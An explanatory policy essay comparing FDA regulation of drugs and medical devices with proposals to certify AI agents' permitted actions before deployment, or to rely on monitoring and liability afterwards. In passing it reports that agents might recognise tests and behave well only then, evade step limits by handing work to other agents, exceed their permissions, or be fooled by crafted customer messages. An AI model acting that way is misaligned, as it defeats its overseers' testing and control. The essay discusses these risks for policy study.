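# Declaring and certifying what AI agents may do before deployment, compared with monitoring them afterwards: the evidence from drugs and medical devices

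## Action spaces, certification and the three ways medicines and devices are regulated

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds by reading complaints, looking up orders and sending money back. A regulator could require the shop to list what the agent may do and have someone certify the list before the agent is released. Or it could let the shop release the agent without certification, but require it to keep records and hold it responsible for the results. Governments have used both methods on drugs and medical devices for decades, and researchers have measured many of the effects.

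The agent acts through tool calls. A tool call is a request to a program or service, such as "refund order 17, 40 dollars". The action space is the set of actions the agent can take, and the permitted action space is the part of that set it is allowed to take. Even a simple agent has a large action space. If the shop has 10,000 open orders and the refund tool accepts any amount from one cent to 500 dollars, there are 500 million different refund calls. The shop cannot list every permitted call, so it has to define them with rules, such as "never refund more than the customer paid".

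The main reason to regulate an agent's actions rather than the harm they cause is that actions are easier to see. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that developers define an agent's action space when they build it, and that the agent's actions are directly observable, whereas the state of the world around it is often hard even to define. Osogami is writing about agents that could cause human extinction, but the observation also holds for small agents, such as one that issues refunds. So does the paper's main warning, that actions which are harmless one at a time can add up to a harmful sequence. One refund of 40 dollars is fine, but forty of them to the same address in a week probably aren't, and a rule that checks each call in isolation will let all forty through.

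### Declaring, certifying, enforcing, monitoring

A law could separately require four things that people who argue about rules for agents often conflate. A declaration is a written statement, made before deployment, of the agent's permitted action space. Certification is a finding by someone other than the maker that the declaration is adequate and that the agent keeps to it. Enforcement in operation means using software outside the agent to block any action that is not permitted. Monitoring after release means collecting logs, complaints and incident reports from use, and acting on them.

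Enforcement and certification catch different failures. Suppose a shop's agent tries to refund 4,000 dollars on a 40-dollar order, either because it misplaced a decimal point or because a customer typed a message designed to fool it. Enforcement blocks the refund in both cases, provided the shop wrote a rule against it, but a certificate alone does not.

Suppose the rules let the agent change the bank account that receives a refund, because an engineer copied the permission from another system. Enforcement would not stop the harmful call, because the rules permit it. A certifier reading the declaration might remove the permission. The engineer might even remove it without being asked, after having to write it down and explain it.

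A customer may also discover that the agent refunds 40 dollars for an empty box. Every call the agent makes is within the rules, and quite possibly neither the shop nor the certifier thought of empty boxes. Monitoring can find this, but only after the first losses and if somebody in the warehouse complains or somebody reads the logs.

A declaration that nobody certifies or enforces prevents little on the day of release, but it gives outsiders a baseline for detecting later changes. If the shop gives the agent a new tool six months after release, an outsider with the declaration can see that the agent now does something the shop never mentioned.

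### The gate for new drugs

Medicine has three relevant methods of regulation: review before sale, public registration of trials, and surveillance after release. US drug law at first relied almost entirely on punishment after the fact. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) recounts that under the 1906 drug law, makers sent the government no information before selling a drug, and the government had to prove a label false and misleading to get the drug off the market. For false therapeutic claims, a 1912 amendment also required proof of intent to defraud. Prosecutors took the seller of Banbar, a horsetail-weed extract for diabetes, to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the seller.

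Two disasters led Congress to require evidence about drugs before they could be sold. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a poisonous chemical relative of antifreeze, killed 107 people. The following year Congress passed an act requiring makers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Thalidomide, a German sleeping pill, left thousands of babies in Western Europe malformed. It never won approval in the United States, according to *Part III*, a chapter of FDA's own history, but it gave Congress the occasion in 1962 to require proof of effectiveness too.

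The 1962 amendments also required the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve an application before it could take effect. Under the 1938 act, Meadows notes, an application took effect automatically if the agency did not act on it in time. Anyone drafting a filing requirement for agents would have to choose between these two rules, and the choice matters a good deal when the regulator is short of staff.

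Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the resulting system "approval regulation". The regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may proceed. Their definition requires both the testing and the veto, so it excludes the many rules that only require tests and the many licences that can be refused without any testing.

In practice a company with a promising molecule tests it first on animals. It then files an investigational new drug application containing the animal data, manufacturing information and plans for the human studies. FDA has 30 days to let the trials begin or put them on hold. The trials come in phases, and FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives their usual size and how many drugs survive each:

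| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of efficacy, side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a specific population | About 25–30% |

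Multiplying the figures in the last column gives the share of drugs entering Phase 1 that get past Phase 3, roughly six or seven in every hundred. Most of the filtering happens before the regulator makes its final decision. This fits Carpenter and Ezell's remark that the main cost of this kind of gatekeeping comes from the required experiments rather than the decision itself.

The company then submits a dossier called a new drug application. It must include reports of all studies, the data and analyses, any foreign results, safety updates and a proposed label. According to FDA's *Step 4*, which covers the review, the agency can refuse to file an incomplete application, and otherwise takes 6 to 10 months to decide. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and inspectors travel to trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated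 or withheld results.

Regulators choose how much evidence to require, and FDA changed its standard this year. Its old default was two large controlled trials. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that the agency would now accept one adequate trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts. Prasad and Makary present the statistical case for the old rule fairly. If a drug does nothing, a single trial will wrongly favour it about 250 times in 10,000, and two trials will both do so about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 squared). They reply that developers now rarely test a drug without prior reason to think it works, and that two badly designed trials reassure people more than they should.

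If the drug passes, FDA and the company agree on the wording of the label (the prescribing information), which states what the drug is for, how to use it and what to watch for. The label then has legal force. FDA's *Step 5*, on safety monitoring, explains that the company generally needs FDA's approval before it changes the formulation, labelling or dosage strength, and that it may not advertise unapproved uses. Using an approved product for a purpose the regulator did not approve is called off-label use. The advertising ban restricts the company but does not stop the drug from having an effect when it is used off-label.

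### Two gates for devices

US law sorts medical devices, from tongue depressors to heart valves, into three classes by risk. Class III covers devices that support or sustain life, are substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. These need premarket approval, which FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes as the most stringent type of device application. The maker submits laboratory studies on subjects such as wear, toxicity and shelf life, and results from clinical investigations, including complications, device failures and patient complaints. FDA's *PMA Review Process* lists four steps: a check that the application is complete, an in-depth review, a recommendation from an advisory committee, and a final decision.

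FDA approves a device for stated uses, and judges it safe only for particular people under particular conditions of use. In judging safety and effectiveness, it considers the people the device is intended for, the conditions of use that the labelling suggests, the probable benefit weighed against probable injury, and the device's reliability.

Most devices instead go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, which defends this route, reports that 98% of devices needing premarket review went through 510(k) clearance and about 2% through premarket approval or a humanitarian variant of it. The count is old, but 510(k) clearance is still the usual route.

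According to the 2009 version of an FDA guide, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is also the same, it is equivalent. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the difference raises no new questions of safety and effectiveness and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA usually decided in under 90 days, and it did not inspect the factory first.

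Any legally marketed device of the right kind can serve as the predicate, including one that was itself cleared by comparison with an earlier device. A chain of clearances can therefore lead back to a device sold before 28 May 1976, when the device law took effect, and that device may never have had a premarket review. Clearance establishes that a new device is about as good as an older one, but not how good the older one was.

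A device maker needs a new 510(k) for a major change of intended use or for a modification that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the maker initially decides whether a modification is of that kind. Makers who expect to alter a device often, especially software, can now also use a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes, with tests for each, and which the regulator authorises in advance. An agent whose maker updates it every few weeks would need a similar plan.

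### Registering a trial

Registration works quite differently because it gives nobody a veto. Pre-registration means publicly recording a study's plan and main outcome before the results are known. If investigators register deaths as the main outcome of a heart drug trial and then publish a paper about blood pressure instead, readers can detect the change.

In the United States the registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, and section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to use it. According to the registry's summary, *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule* (January 2019 version), the law covers controlled drug trials other than Phase 1 trials, and device trials other than small feasibility studies. The sponsor must register the trial no later than 21 days after the first participant enrols, and must generally submit results within 12 months after investigators finish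 collecting data on the primary outcome. The submission includes figures for the primary and secondary outcomes, adverse events, the full protocol and the statistical analysis plan.

The registry's rules have gaps. The deadline for filing the plan falls after the trial has begun, though normally well before anyone knows the results. A sponsor seeking a product's first approval can delay reporting results for up to two years after certifying that it is seeking that approval. And if FDA has not yet approved or cleared a device, the registry ordinarily withholds the plan from the public until it does, so outsiders cannot always read the plan in advance.

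FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists only eight notices of noncompliance, the earliest dated April 2021, and shows no fine for any of them, although the possible penalties are heavy. When FDA issued its first notice, over an unreported trial, National Law Review gave the possible fine as up to 10,000 dollars a day. Sponsors who hold federal grants can also lose that funding. Registration relies on premarket review in one respect, because certain applications to FDA must include a certificate that the applicant has complied with the registry's rules.

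### After release

No trial can find every side effect. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that no one in a large Phase 3 trial of 3,000 people will have it, even if they all take the drug. Postmarket surveillance, the medical form of monitoring after release, exists for this reason. It has several parts, which differ a lot in strength.

The most basic monitoring tool is the adverse event report, a notice that something bad happened to someone using a product. For devices, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, while clinicians and patients may choose to, according to the industry association AdvaMed. In March 2026 FDA began moving its seven databases of these reports into one system, and said it had been receiving around 6 million reports a year. The reports can reveal a suspicious cluster, but they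 can't by themselves give the rate of adverse events, because nobody files a report when a device works, and a product with more users will collect more reports.

Registries and health records supply the missing denominator, the number of people who used a product. A registry follows everyone who receives a particular hip implant, for example, whether or not anything goes wrong. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative searches electronic health records, insurance claims and registries for the same purpose, so it doesn't depend on people reporting problems.

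FDA can also require a company to study a device after it reaches the market. It can make a post-approval study a condition of premarket approval. According to a draft guidance (FDA, 2021), section 522 of the main food and drug statute also lets the agency order surveillance of certain Class II and Class III devices, either when it allows them onto the market or at any time afterwards. The guidance defines this surveillance as "active, systematic, scientifically valid" collection and analysis of data, which is a much higher standard than gathering complaints.

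When all this turns up a problem, the milder remedy is a new warning on the label and the stronger one is a recall, in which the firm removes the product from the market. The firm may act on its own initiative, at FDA's request or on FDA's order, and most recalls are voluntary. FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* grades them. Class I, the most serious, means a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and in Class III harm is unlikely. (Recall classes run in the opposite direction to device classes, where III is the dangerous end.)

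### What corresponds to what

Carpenter and Ezell complain that comparisons between FDA and AI regulation have mostly proceeded by "vague metaphors". A first step away from metaphor is to fix the unit. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that FDA's approach carries over most directly to a particular application of AI, where someone can check whether the product is safe and does its job, and much less well to the general-purpose model underneath, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. The refund agent is an application. With that as the unit, the parts line up roughly like this:

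| In medicine | For an agent |
| --- | --- |
| Phased trials and dossier; premarket approval of a device | Tests in a simulated shop, then on a few real customers, with a certifier who can refuse release |
| 510(k) clearance | Admission because the agent has the same task and limits as one already in use |
| Approved label | Declaration of the permitted action space, which the maker may not widen without a new filing |
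| Registered trial plan | Public declaration, for later comparison with the agent's logs |
| Adverse event reports | Incident reports from shops and customers |
| Registries, Sentinel, section 522 studies | Complete logs of tool calls, and studies that a regulator orders |
| Recall | Switching off a version of the agent, or removing one of its tools |

A declaration does about as much as a label or a registered plan, and considerably less than a trial. A label commits a company to certain uses and a registered plan commits investigators to a certain outcome, so other people can hold them to it later. None of the three measures harm. The shop could file an accurate declaration for an agent that regularly gives money to fraudsters. Thalidomide is therefore an argument for testing, and for certification if the certifier demands tests, but a weak argument for a filing requirement alone. Evidence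 on whether registration changed trial sponsors' behaviour is much more relevant to that requirement.

Certification, as defined here, is also narrower than drug approval. FDA decides whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, whereas a certifier decides only whether an agent's limits are adequate and whether the agent stays within them. A certifier could therefore pass an agent that isn't useful.

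The table omits enforcement during operation because drugs have no equivalent. The closest equivalent in medicine may be the dose limit built into some infusion pumps, which a nurse cannot override. Software can block tool calls that an agent's declaration does not permit. An enforced declaration could therefore be stronger in this respect than any drug label, which cannot stop the wrong patient from taking a pill.

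There are three main positions on how to regulate what AI agents may do. The first would forbid release until someone has certified a declaration of the agent's permitted actions. The second would let makers release first, and rely on monitoring and on liability, the maker's duty to pay for harm. The third would require a declaration before release but no approval, and would check the agent against the declaration in use. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much harm premarket review catches, whether a public declaration changes what people do afterwards, whether monitoring finds harm in time, and what a premarket requirement costs. The rest is about whether anyone can specify and enforce an agent's permitted actions, and whether agents meet the conditions that make drug approval workable, such as an identifiable product and measurable risks.

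## The case for certification before deployment

People who want certification before release argue first that some harm can't be undone. If a shop's agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop can ask for the money back or absorb the loss. If the agent emails the customer database to a stranger, a fine may deter other shops, but the addresses stay leaked. Supporters are often worried about much worse harm. Osogami notes that nobody can safely test in the real world whether an agent could cause human extinction, because a failed test could itself do irreversible harm.

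This argument applies only to agent actions that could do irreversible damage. A regulator could require certification for tool calls that delete, publish or pay a stranger, but let the agent look up orders without it. Current proposals mostly sort AI systems by capability, which is a less precise way to judge whether damage can be reversed.

Another argument for certification is that an agent's maker knows more about it than the customer does. The maker knows which tools it connected, what went wrong in testing and which repairs it put off to meet a launch date, while the customer sees only a chat window. Admitting a weakness usually reduces sales, so the maker has a reason to keep quiet even if it has done nothing shameful. The AI Now Institute makes this point about the whole AI industry and compares it with drugs before regulation. It cites Amy Kapczynski, one of the project's advisers,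 who argued that people didn't know much about how drugs worked until an agency existed to push companies into finding out. The institute thinks that getting companies to produce such knowledge is the part of the FDA's work that AI most urgently needs.

A duty to publish test results would reveal some of what the maker knows, but a company could respond by running few tests. A regulator's power to block sales gives the company a stronger reason to test, because it cannot sell the product without evidence. AI Now argues that a regulator's power and a company's incentive to comply are both greatest just before a product reaches the market, and that FDA's ability to act drops significantly afterwards. It says rich technology firms treat fines as an item in their annual budgets. Doctors can also decline to recommend a drug and insurers can decline to pay for it, a check that AI mostly lacks.

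AI Now does criticise FDA, saying that the agency's hurdles hinder competition and that its reliance on industry fees gives companies leverage over it. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It also wants regulators to ask whether a product works, because they can't weigh its risks against its benefits without measuring the benefits.

Finally, monitoring can detect a problem only after it has hurt people. Suppose an agent leaks a private file in one conversation in 10,000. If it holds a million conversations a day, it will leak about 100 files on the first day. A drug trial with 3,000 participants would probably miss a side effect that rare. But simulated customers are much cheaper than patients, so the agent's maker could run 50,000 simulated conversations and have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one leak. In this respect, the case for testing before deployment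 is stronger for agents than for drugs.

Testing an agent in simulation assumes that it will behave the same way in the shop. Osogami warns that advanced agents may recognise a test and behave well during it, or behave well until a set date after deployment. The reviewers' veto also adds only delay unless they catch harm that the maker's own tests would miss. The history of drug and device review offers some evidence of how often they do.

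### What each proposal would gate

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI in October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. According to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Hinton said on a podcast broadcast on 6 October that nobody can simply invent a drug and put it on the market. The company first has to persuade the FDA, which costs around a billion dollars, and Hinton thinks AI should face at least that requirement. He said his guess was that only a year or two remained before the situation became much worse.

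According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), another Chinese account, Hinton took to the idea at a closed briefing for US senators. He wants companies to show that a product is safe before they release it. At present, they release it and the public discovers the problems. He doesn't want AI development to stop. The billion-dollar comparison fits a company training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, but it would be absurd for a shop that uses an agent to handle refunds.

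Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had already proposed something similar in a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, developers of advanced AI would have to submit their language models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes what appears to be the same bill slightly differently. In that account, the ban on deployment applies to developers who don't comply with the programme, and the penalty is at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Except for the richest companies, a penalty that large would answer AI Now's complaint about fines. But a duty to take part in testing is weaker than a veto, because a developer might take part, get a bad report and release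 the model anyway.

On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published its proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The act would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. The institute cites the risks of cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human control. In 2024 it had asked for licences for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and for auditors with the authority to prohibit a release. An outright ban goes further than drug approval, which allows even a very toxic drug if trials show that it helps patients enough.

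Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes government controls that would begin before commercial release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five elements for legislation on frontier AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the central one, mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could then block a model's commercial release, its training or its use inside the company. The nearest medical equivalent is the FDA's power to put human trials on hold.

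Amodei would also require companies to assess risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model with much greater capabilities to help build its successors. The last measure would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei wants these rules to be mandatory because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, however careful the others are.

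Amodei, a prominent supporter of certification, wants companies to be liable as well. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from being sued, and that liability alone would not ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. So the debate over certification and liability is partly about whether liability is enough.

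A company head who asks for regulation invites some suspicion. In 2024, AI Now asked whether a licensing scheme of the sort Microsoft had lobbied for would favour the dominant companies, and the question applies to Anthropic too. It applies more strongly to a plan from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* describes a US-led standards body, funded by the AI labs, that would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown. The plan is based on FINRA, the body through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers.

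None of these plans is law, and Stanton reports doubts that any will become law soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### Osogami's limit on acting alone

Any law that requires certification before deployment has to specify which systems need it. Legislators have often relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was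 trained on 15 trillion fragments, so the estimate is about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the Act's threshold.

Osogami objects that an agent can gain much of its ability while in use, by working through many possible plans before it acts. Regulators also can't easily count those operations, because several companies may run the same agent in parallel, one run may reuse the saved results of another, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

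Osogami proposes to regulate how long an agent may act without a human. Developers can spot and remove plainly harmful single actions when they build the agent, and a combination of a few actions is not much more dangerous than the actions alone. But nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is safe, so Osogami would prohibit such sequences. The simplest form of the rule is inductive: if people know that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, they may treat sequences of up to T actions as low risk and let the agent take T steps alone. Presumably, if experience at T is good, the limit can then rise to T + 1, much as a Phase 1 drug trial raises the dose in small steps.

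This is the closest published argument for regulating an agent's action space, although it proposes a limit rather than a declaration, and its premises hold in some cases but not others. Developers know the action space when they build it from narrow tools, such as the refund tool. But many agents can also write and run programs, and a single action, "run this program", can contain a million steps. The developer knows the tool's name but very little about what the agent will do with it. Free text poses a similar problem, because a message can persuade a person to do what the agent can't do itself. Osogami gives the example of a woman who lost 830,000 euros after AI-generated photos and news articles convinced her that she was dating an actor.

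The paper's premise that each single action is harmless holds only "under normal states", so whether an action is harmless still depends on the state of the world. Refunding order 17 is harmless if the customer sent back the goods but causes a loss if the box was empty, and the tool call is identical in both cases.

The induction can also fail very early. Suppose an agent has one tool that deletes old backups and another that resets the live database. The shop can recover from either action alone but not from both, so evidence that every one-step sequence is safe doesn't show that two-step sequences are. A careful engineer would notice this pair. But if an agent has ten possible calls at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10²⁰ of twenty, too many for testing to cover. Osogami suggests treating a sequence as low risk if it is similar enough to one with a good record,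 which requires a measure of similarity that would not rate the backup example as low risk.

Some of the paper's objections to counting computation also apply to counting actions. An agent that must stop after T steps can leave notes for another agent to continue from, or ten agents can take T steps each. A supervisor who clicks "approve" without reading in effect restarts the count. A law would have to define where one sequence ends and the next begins, and companies would have a strong incentive to seek a definition that allows more actions.

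A certifier can still check a limit on actions more easily than a promise about outcomes, though this is a more modest claim. For example, "No more than three refunds to one address in a week without human approval" is a rule about sequences that is easy to write and test. But somebody had to think about refund fraud to write it, and a general limit on the number of steps would not have produced it.

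### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The closest existing law to this position is the part of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but the refund agent normally would not.

The Act bases its duties on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the maker specifies, including its context and conditions. Before selling the system, the maker has to identify and reduce its risks, test it, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it keep logs automatically. The maker also compiles technical documentation on how the system works, how well it performs and what could foreseeably go wrong. The system then goes through conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements.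 After that, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and may put the CE mark on the product.

For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the maker carries out this assessment itself. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body, and AI inside regulated products goes through the procedure that already applies to the product. Much of the Act's high-risk regime is therefore closer to a compulsory declaration, with penalties for getting it wrong, than to certification.

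The declaration might not specify which actions an agent is allowed to take. If the agent that ranks applicants can also send email and book interviews, the email and calendar programs should appear in its documentation, which must explain how the system interacts with outside software. The instructions must describe the arrangements for human oversight, and the person in charge must be able to override the agent or stop it. But the Act doesn't expressly require a closed list of permitted tool calls, such as "may invite an applicant, may not reject one", or software outside the agent that blocks everything else. A conscientious maker might well supply both to reduce risk, but another could describe the purpose accurately, pass its own assessment and still leave the agent able to email anybody.

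The EU AI Act's rules on changes to a system would suit agents. A maker needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the maker specified them in the original assessment, much like FDA's predetermined change control plan. The Act also requires businesses that use a high-risk system to follow its instructions, whereas American doctors may prescribe a drug off-label.

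None of this has been tested in practice yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Models and declared actions

Most of the well-known supporters of premarket approval want it for powerful models. Amodei and Hassabis want this, the two American bills would require it, and Hinton's call is usually understood in the same way. A declaration of permitted actions describes an agent, and the same model can run both a refund agent with three tools and an agent that manages a company's payroll. Testing the model would not reveal that an engineer had given the refund agent permission to change bank details. Support for approving models is therefore not evidence of support for certifying what agents may do, and some of these people might think such certification irrelevant.

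Some people who take the risks seriously also criticize approval of models. Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons to think that approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if applied simplistically. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that requiring approval before deployment comes too late, since thieves can steal a company's discoveries before it deploys anything. He adds that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He expects companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that people will dispute the evidence but still wants the government to have the power to block a model, because the alternative is to trust the companies' judgement.

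A supporter of certified declarations can reply that the argument about hidden knowledge and the argument for a veto apply equally to agents, while Westover's point about safety cases is much weaker for them. The certifier of the refund agent has to show, for example, that the payment service rejects any refund larger than the customer paid, whatever the agent requests. It doesn't have to show that the model inside the agent is safe in general. AI Now's conclusion that FDA's methods fit applications better than the underlying models supports this reply.

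Tests of the model would still help the certifier. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in 2026 over doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. IT之家 reports that Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at the company, said the model had improved at long, difficult tasks but still had weaknesses in keeping to its permissions. A certifier who knew a model had this weakness should not accept an agent built on it without external enforcement of the agent's permissions.

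Hinton and Amodei are concerned about harms such as biological weapons and loss of control, and certifying a shop's agent does little to prevent either. A model can also be dangerous inside the company that made it, before there is a product to certify, which is why Amodei wants models to pass a check before internal use too. Certified action spaces look most practical for agents with a few narrow tools, whose mistakes are often easy to reverse. The argument from irreversible harm is much stronger for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, but it is far from clear what its maker would declare.

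## The case for release followed by monitoring and liability

Opponents of certification argue that the makers of some agents wouldn't know what uses to declare. Suppose a company sells an agent with a web browser, an email account and permission to run its own programs. One customer uses it to book flights, another to reconcile invoices, and a third for a job the company never imagined. FDA can weigh a drug's benefits against its risks because the drug has a stated use. This agent has none, so a regulator would have to judge it for every possible use, or judge it for a few and hope the results hold for the rest.

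*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, makes this point about AI models, which it calls general-purpose tools with countless safe uses and some dangerous ones. (The essay refers to its writers' own 2023 critique of AI licensing, which AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* credits to Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson.)

An agent's harms also depend on where it is used. Deleting duplicate files is routine in a photographer's archive but dangerous in a hospital's records, and the maker may not know where a customer plans to use the agent. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) therefore proposes starting from existing law and governing AI applications sector by sector. Health regulators would monitor agents in hospitals, and bank regulators would monitor those in banks.

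Another argument is that use reveals problems that tests miss. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that standards should grow out of practitioners' experience "rather than conjecture". Nobody at the refund shop considered that a customer might return an empty box until one did. Once the shop knows, it can change the rule for every copy of the agent that afternoon, whereas a surgeon can't update a faulty hip implant. But the evidence from medicine is mixed on how quickly people notice such problems.

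Delay also leads to deaths and lost income. The essay's main example is beta blockers, heart drugs that reached Americans years after they reached Europeans. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for a harmful drug but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting for a good one. It then contrasts the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current.

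That comparison overstates the problem, because most of those years go to research and trials, and the FDA's decision takes 6 to 10 months. Even so, a six-month review would take up 40 to 60% of such a model's useful life. Checking a refund agent's three tools should take far less time, unless there is a long queue.

Finally, supporters say that the law already punishes harm. An employer breaks the same law whether an agent or a manager rejects applicants because of their race. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. And when the refund agent gives money to fraudsters, the shop bears the loss, so it has good reason to fix the agent even without a regulator or a lawsuit.

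The essay also objects on constitutional grounds that requiring a licence for a tool that generates speech looks like prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. This objection is more persuasive for a model that writes essays than for an agent that issues refunds or deletes files.

### The White House position

The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of this view, though its support has been inconsistent. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the administration might allow the release of advanced models only after they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". In May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) complained that such talk abandoned the light-touch policy the administration had announced a couple of months earlier.

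Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI," according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He objected to a central agency that would make a company hire "a team of lawyers" before it could release a model.

Yet a few weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model and had paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that an executive order on frontier AI may in practice have created an FDA for AI. Under the order, companies have had models evaluated, kept them off the market and then released them again. The institute complained that no one knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. By Krishnan's own standard this may be worse than a licence,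 because a company faces the delay without a published test to prepare for.

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, says that safety is the developers' job and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Congress seems unlikely to impose a different policy soon. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) judged in September that consensus on federal rules was "almost unimaginable this year".

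### The capture objection

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but Sacks uses the phrase for a company that frightens the government into passing rules the company can meet and its rivals can't. The Decoder connects the accusation to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on AI transparency.

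*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) sets out both sides of the argument when it resumed in August 2026. Responding to criticism on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. In the exchange that followed, Sacks wrote that any AI agency would be like the DMV, the American driver-licensing department known for its queues. He argued that models would have to wait for testing and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

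Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000, though Kahn grants that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. Some of China's rules, such as those on identifying AI-generated content, are already stricter than those in the United States.

Big AI companies keep asking for regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law on frontier models, according to the Daily Herald. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Both Sacks's theory and the theory that all three are frightened predict these requests, so looking at who would have to pay is more useful.

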